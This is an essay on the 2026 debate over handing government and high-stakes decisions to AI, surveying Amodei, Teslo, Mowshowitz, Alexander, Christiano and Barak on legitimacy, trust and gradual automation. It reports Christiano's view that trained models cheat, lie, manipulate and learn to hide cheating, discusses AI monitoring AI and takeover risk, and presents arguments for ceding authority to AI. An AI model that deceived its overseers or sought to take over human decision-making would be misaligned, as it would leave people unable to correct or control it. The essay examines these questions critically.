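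Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* followed on 11 November. She had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and was surprised by how many people there considered rule by a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes. An AI builder told her such rule was much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. Teslo asked what democracy would mean in such a world and when most of humanity would consent to it. She did not claim that a handover was coming. She also noted that being close to a technology doesn't make people especially good at predicting its effects.

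Executives joined the debate the same month. Sam Altman said that offering people a cure for cancer in return for "all agency and control and voice in the future" would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* reports that he was reacting to an Anthropic mathematician who believed that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody had verified the proof. Wang thought people could build AI that gave everyone more agency, but only if the whole industry left its "default path".

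On 25 November, a week after Anthropic's stock market debut, Axios reported that rival executives were pushing back against a view common inside the company. According to Yeni Şafak's summary, unnamed sources familiar with internal discussions said that some employees associated with Dario Amodei agreed that humans will and should hand over authority to AI safely, and not fight to keep it. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed this, saying that Amodei had consistently supported human supervision and that the company trains Claude to preserve human control.

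Axios published little evidence for the claim. Apart from its sources, it had a slide from several years ago, revealed in litigation, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Competitors also had a reason to distance themselves from the idea, because they privately worried that talk of ceding control would increase political opposition to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz read "top AI executives" as largely code for a line that often comes from OpenAI, and he thought the framing was uncharitable. The Axios report may well be accurate about some employees, but it does not show what Anthropic intends as a company.

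Amodei answered the same day in a post that NDTV Profit printed in full. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and said that turning over governance to AI was a terrible idea. He wrote that if he thought it was a good idea, he would advocate it publicly, as he had with other unpopular views.

Two of his earlier remarks complicate his denial. The Straits Times cites a February interview with *The New York Times* in which he said that when lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would order humans and other AIs around. The first remark could apply to driving a car or diagnosing a disease, which he still thinks AI should often do. The second is harder to reconcile with his post, though he could predict that outcome and still oppose it.

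Readers of Amodei's work disagree about whether to believe his denial that he supports a handover to AI. In a review on 4 December, Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest he came to finding contrary evidence was a 2023 slide, but he doubted that it had gone through full corporate approval and pointed out that Amodei wasn't the one speaking. The next day, Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. He also repeated Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. Amodei's repeated public statements are probably better evidence of what he advocates than an inference from his writing, though they are weaker evidence of where his company's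 products will lead.

### Reasons to hand decisions over

People may become unable to supervise AI. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes a possible near future with billions of AI agents that think much faster than people and outperform the best of them at almost everything. If one billion agents each made 100 decisions a day, and a million people spent eight hours a day checking those decisions, each person would have about 0.3 seconds per decision. Other AI systems would have to do nearly all of the checking, and people would depend on those systems. On this view, people will end up trusting AI in any case, so they should choose which AI to trust while they still can.

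Researchers at Redwood Research have considered a narrower step, in which developers would first defer to AI on safety research. If an AI were trustworthy and better than any human at this research, it could evaluate the next system better than people could, and each later system could evaluate its successor. But the first system would have to be trustworthy, and people would have to check that themselves. Amodei calls AI an incredibly valuable tool for alignment research but warns that developers may not be able to trust its work.

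Refusing to hand decisions to AI could also leave power with someone worse. Alexander's first version depends on this argument, since his alternative to an AI army that believes in democracy is an AI army that obeys a few people. He reasons similarly about companies and countries racing to build superintelligence. Zvi reports in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander supports a global pause but opposes telling careful developers to stop unilaterally, because their rivals would carry on. By the same logic, a careful government that insisted on human decisions might lose to a reckless one whose AI acted faster.

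Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. The argument about rivals is also incomplete when applied to handovers, because a careful government gains nothing by handing its decisions to an AI faster than its rival if its own AI turns out to be untrustworthy.

The most ambitious reason is that AI might govern better. Alexander thinks many politicians are really bad, and that fifty more years of decline at the recent rate would probably end in dictatorship, civil war or annihilation. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that it is very important to give AI most high-stakes decisions once it is aligned, coherent and well tested. The post also favours AI that reflects on philosophy and changes its values as a result.

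Letting an AI revise its values is appealing because an AI that permanently enforced the moral opinions of 1700 would have defended slavery, and people today presumably have blind spots too. But an AI whose values change is harder to test. Even if developers established that its values were good when they put it in charge, they would still have to predict how those values would change as it reflected. If it later reached a conclusion that horrified everyone, people would not know whether it had made moral progress or gone wrong.

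### Legitimacy, trust and the way back

Amodei objects to governance by AI mainly on grounds of legitimacy. He writes that advocates of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it decides better or faster than democracy. He doubts this, but thinks people should not give up self-determination even if the claim is true. In his view, the argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI".

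This directly challenges Alexander's idea of the state. If government is only a service, the best provider should get the job, but if it is also something citizens do together, handing it to a better provider takes that away from them, however well the provider governs. A woman whose parents chose her career and husband might end up richer and happier than if she had chosen for herself, but few people would say her parents had merely done her a service.

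Alexander's best answer is that if citizens freely vote for Claude 10, it is hard to call the result illegitimate. But an election is legitimate partly because there will be another one. The voters of 2028 cannot choose a president for the voters of 2060. President Claude could therefore be legitimate if it left office after losing, but a single vote could not make a permanent "God" legitimate. Democracies do give some power to unelected officials, such as judges and central bankers, but legislatures can change the laws that grant it.

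Amodei's principle also creates difficulties for him. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that nobody voted to build AGI, and that a truly democratic process would start by asking whether to build it at all. In September Amodei told CBS that a combination of democratically elected governments might eventually oversee companies like his. In a February interview he had suggested that representative governments could have input into Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, but said he wouldn't do this yet because legislatures are so slow. That is close to the efficiency argument he rejects when autocrats make it. He was talking about a training document, not about running a country, but the document matters more as more people rely on Claude.

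All of the stronger proposals assume that somebody has already established that the AI is aligned. Alexander asks readers to accept this for the sake of argument, while Teslo asks how anyone could ever find out. Recent evidence favours Teslo. In his lectures, Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly, so a model that has never been caught may be honest or may just be good at hiding its cheating. Christiano and Wiblin report that none of the proposed fixes is reliable yet.

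How confident people need to be depends on what happens if they refuse. Suppose an aligned AI government would be better than the present one by 1 unit, and a misaligned one would be worse by 100. Let $a$ be the probability that the AI is aligned. If refusing means that life goes on as before, people should hand over only if

$$a - 100(1-a) > 0,$$

which requires $a$ to be above 99%. Now suppose that refusing carries a 20% chance that a tyrant takes over with the help of obedient AI, which would also be worse by 100. Refusing then has an expected value of −20, and people should hand over if $a$ is above about 79%. The numbers are invented, but they show why reasonable people can look at the same AI and disagree. Someone who mostly fears human tyrants will accept a much less certain AI than someone who thinks people can keep muddling through.

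People may also be unable to take the decisions back. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* offers some hope, because it expects people to be busy during a handover, and those who stay involved might keep some of their skill. But people can be busy and successful without learning much. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, describes a friend who set a world record for a computer-assisted run through *Pokémon Blue* by prompting Claude for a couple of days, though he had never run the game before. This is harmless in a video game, but if a finance ministry worked this way for twenty years, none of its many staff would be able to write a budget.

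A government could protect itself by having people decide a random tenth of all cases without the AI's help. The staff would stay in practice, and comparing the results would show how well the AI was doing. But this would give up some of the efficiency that made the handover attractive, and if the AI were better, some of those cases would turn out worse. Officials would have to explain to the people affected why they had not used the AI.

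### Is there another plan?

Mowshowitz thinks that most people who reject handoverism have nothing to put in its place. He finds each alternative he has looked at either worse than a handover or too unstable to last. The only exception he knows of is "to not build superintelligent AIs in the first place". He says AI leaders have no better solution than a handover but know people don't want one, so they talk vaguely about democracy and hope that wiser AIs will help work something out, an approach he calls "The Plan is No Plan".

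His claim concerns systems far more capable than people. He accepts some delegation, writing that "of course" AIs will get some decision-making power, since his own coding session with Claude involves it.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak gives the most specific answer of those Mowshowitz discusses. Barak wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. In Kokotajlo's terms, people would keep the decisions but hand over a good deal of trust, because they would depend on the monitors. Mowshowitz praises Barak's post but points out that the plan needs a cap on the rate of progress and that Barak does not know a good way to set one. Barak expects people to lose control quickly if AI development continues on its current path.

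Others say less about how people would stay in charge. The alignment researcher Jan Leike disavows what Ball calls the silent consensus. Apollo Research wants governments to require reports on how much AI development work companies have automated. These reports would help a government notice a handover in time, but the government would still have to decide how to respond. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon sees a deeper obstacle. He thinks organisations have succeeded largely by committing themselves to AI, so they end up giving more of themselves to it, whatever they originally wanted.

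*AI 2040* goes into more detail than any of these. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), it describes year by year the best course Kokotajlo's group could think of until 2040, and more than a dozen supplements explain how to carry it out. In the story, America makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as it naturally would. The American government realises that it cannot control AI while racing China, and the two countries set up a joint system of regulation. Alexander, who wrote a small part of the plan, says it is meant as a minimum standard, so that voters can ask any politician with a different proposal whether that proposal would lead to an outcome at least as good.

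Yet Teslo also considers *AI 2040* the most concrete account of a handover. A slower pace can therefore still lead to a handover. Some people want more time so that they never have to trust a superintelligence, while others want time to check it properly before trusting it.

Mowshowitz bases his conclusion on the plans he has seen, and someone may yet think of a better one. His own option is not obviously more stable than the others. A ban on superintelligence would have to hold in every country able to build it, and would become harder to enforce as chips and training methods improved. According to Mowshowitz, even Alexander, who wants a global pause, thinks it probably won't happen.

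One clear advantage of waiting is that people can change their minds. A country that decides not to build superintelligence this decade can still build it in the next, but it may have no further choice once it has permanently handed its decisions to AI. Waiting also means losing whatever good the AI would have done in the meantime, which could include saving many lives. Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and he thinks people should probably start slowing down now.

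### Automating tasks and handing over government

Much of Amodei's post depends on the distinction between handing over government to AI, which he rejects completely, and letting AI do larger tasks by itself, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole piece of software. He thinks critics confuse the two. He expects this automation to save many lives, but he would consider slowing or stopping some uses to protect jobs, and he thinks people may want to keep doing some things themselves even if AI does them better. He adds that other companies automate the same tasks while their leaders repeat slogans about human control.

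Most automated tasks have nothing to do with government, and automating more of them would not amount to handing government to AI, though people often argue as if it would. For example, Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, but this does not imply that Anthropic wants Claude to run the country.

Separate tasks handed to AI can add up to a transfer of authority. Imagine a city council that buys one new AI service a year for five years. The first forecasts revenue, the second drafts budget options, the third summarises residents' letters, the fourth ranks contractors' bids, and the fifth checks whether the contractors did the work. Each is a task in Amodei's sense, each saves money, and the councillors still debate and vote on every budget. But if one model provides all five services, it supplies the facts, the options, the public's opinions and the verdict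 on last year's decision. A councillor who suspects that a forecast is wrong can check it only against other work by the same model. The council never voted to hand over government, and it is hard to identify any one contract it should have refused.

The council could avoid this by judging all its services together instead of each purchase separately. Before buying another service, it could ask whether the councillors would still notice a serious error if all the systems they used had the same fault. The first service would pass this test easily, but the fifth would probably fail even though it matters no more than the first. The council could then buy the fifth service from a different supplier or give the job to a person.

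However, somebody has to be responsible for the total amount of automation, and Amodei's post makes this difficult. He writes that there should be no single decision-maker on automation, and that society, governments, companies and individual consumers should each settle some of the questions. This is sensible for cars and cancer drugs. But if everyone decides only about their own tasks, nobody decides the total, and competition pushes each of them to automate a little more. His distinction therefore shows what people should refuse if somebody openly proposes it, but it is less helpful if automation builds up without anyone proposing the total.

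Amodei's hardest case is AI research. Building the next model is a task like writing any other software, but he wants limits on how much of it AI does, because AI might otherwise improve faster than people can control or adjust to. He repeats Anthropic's position that the company doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. So he accepts that people can lose control over much else by automating one task. The Straits Times points out that he did not say where the limit should be, and that Anthropic had told investors in its stock market filing that each new version of Claude "directly accelerates development of the next".
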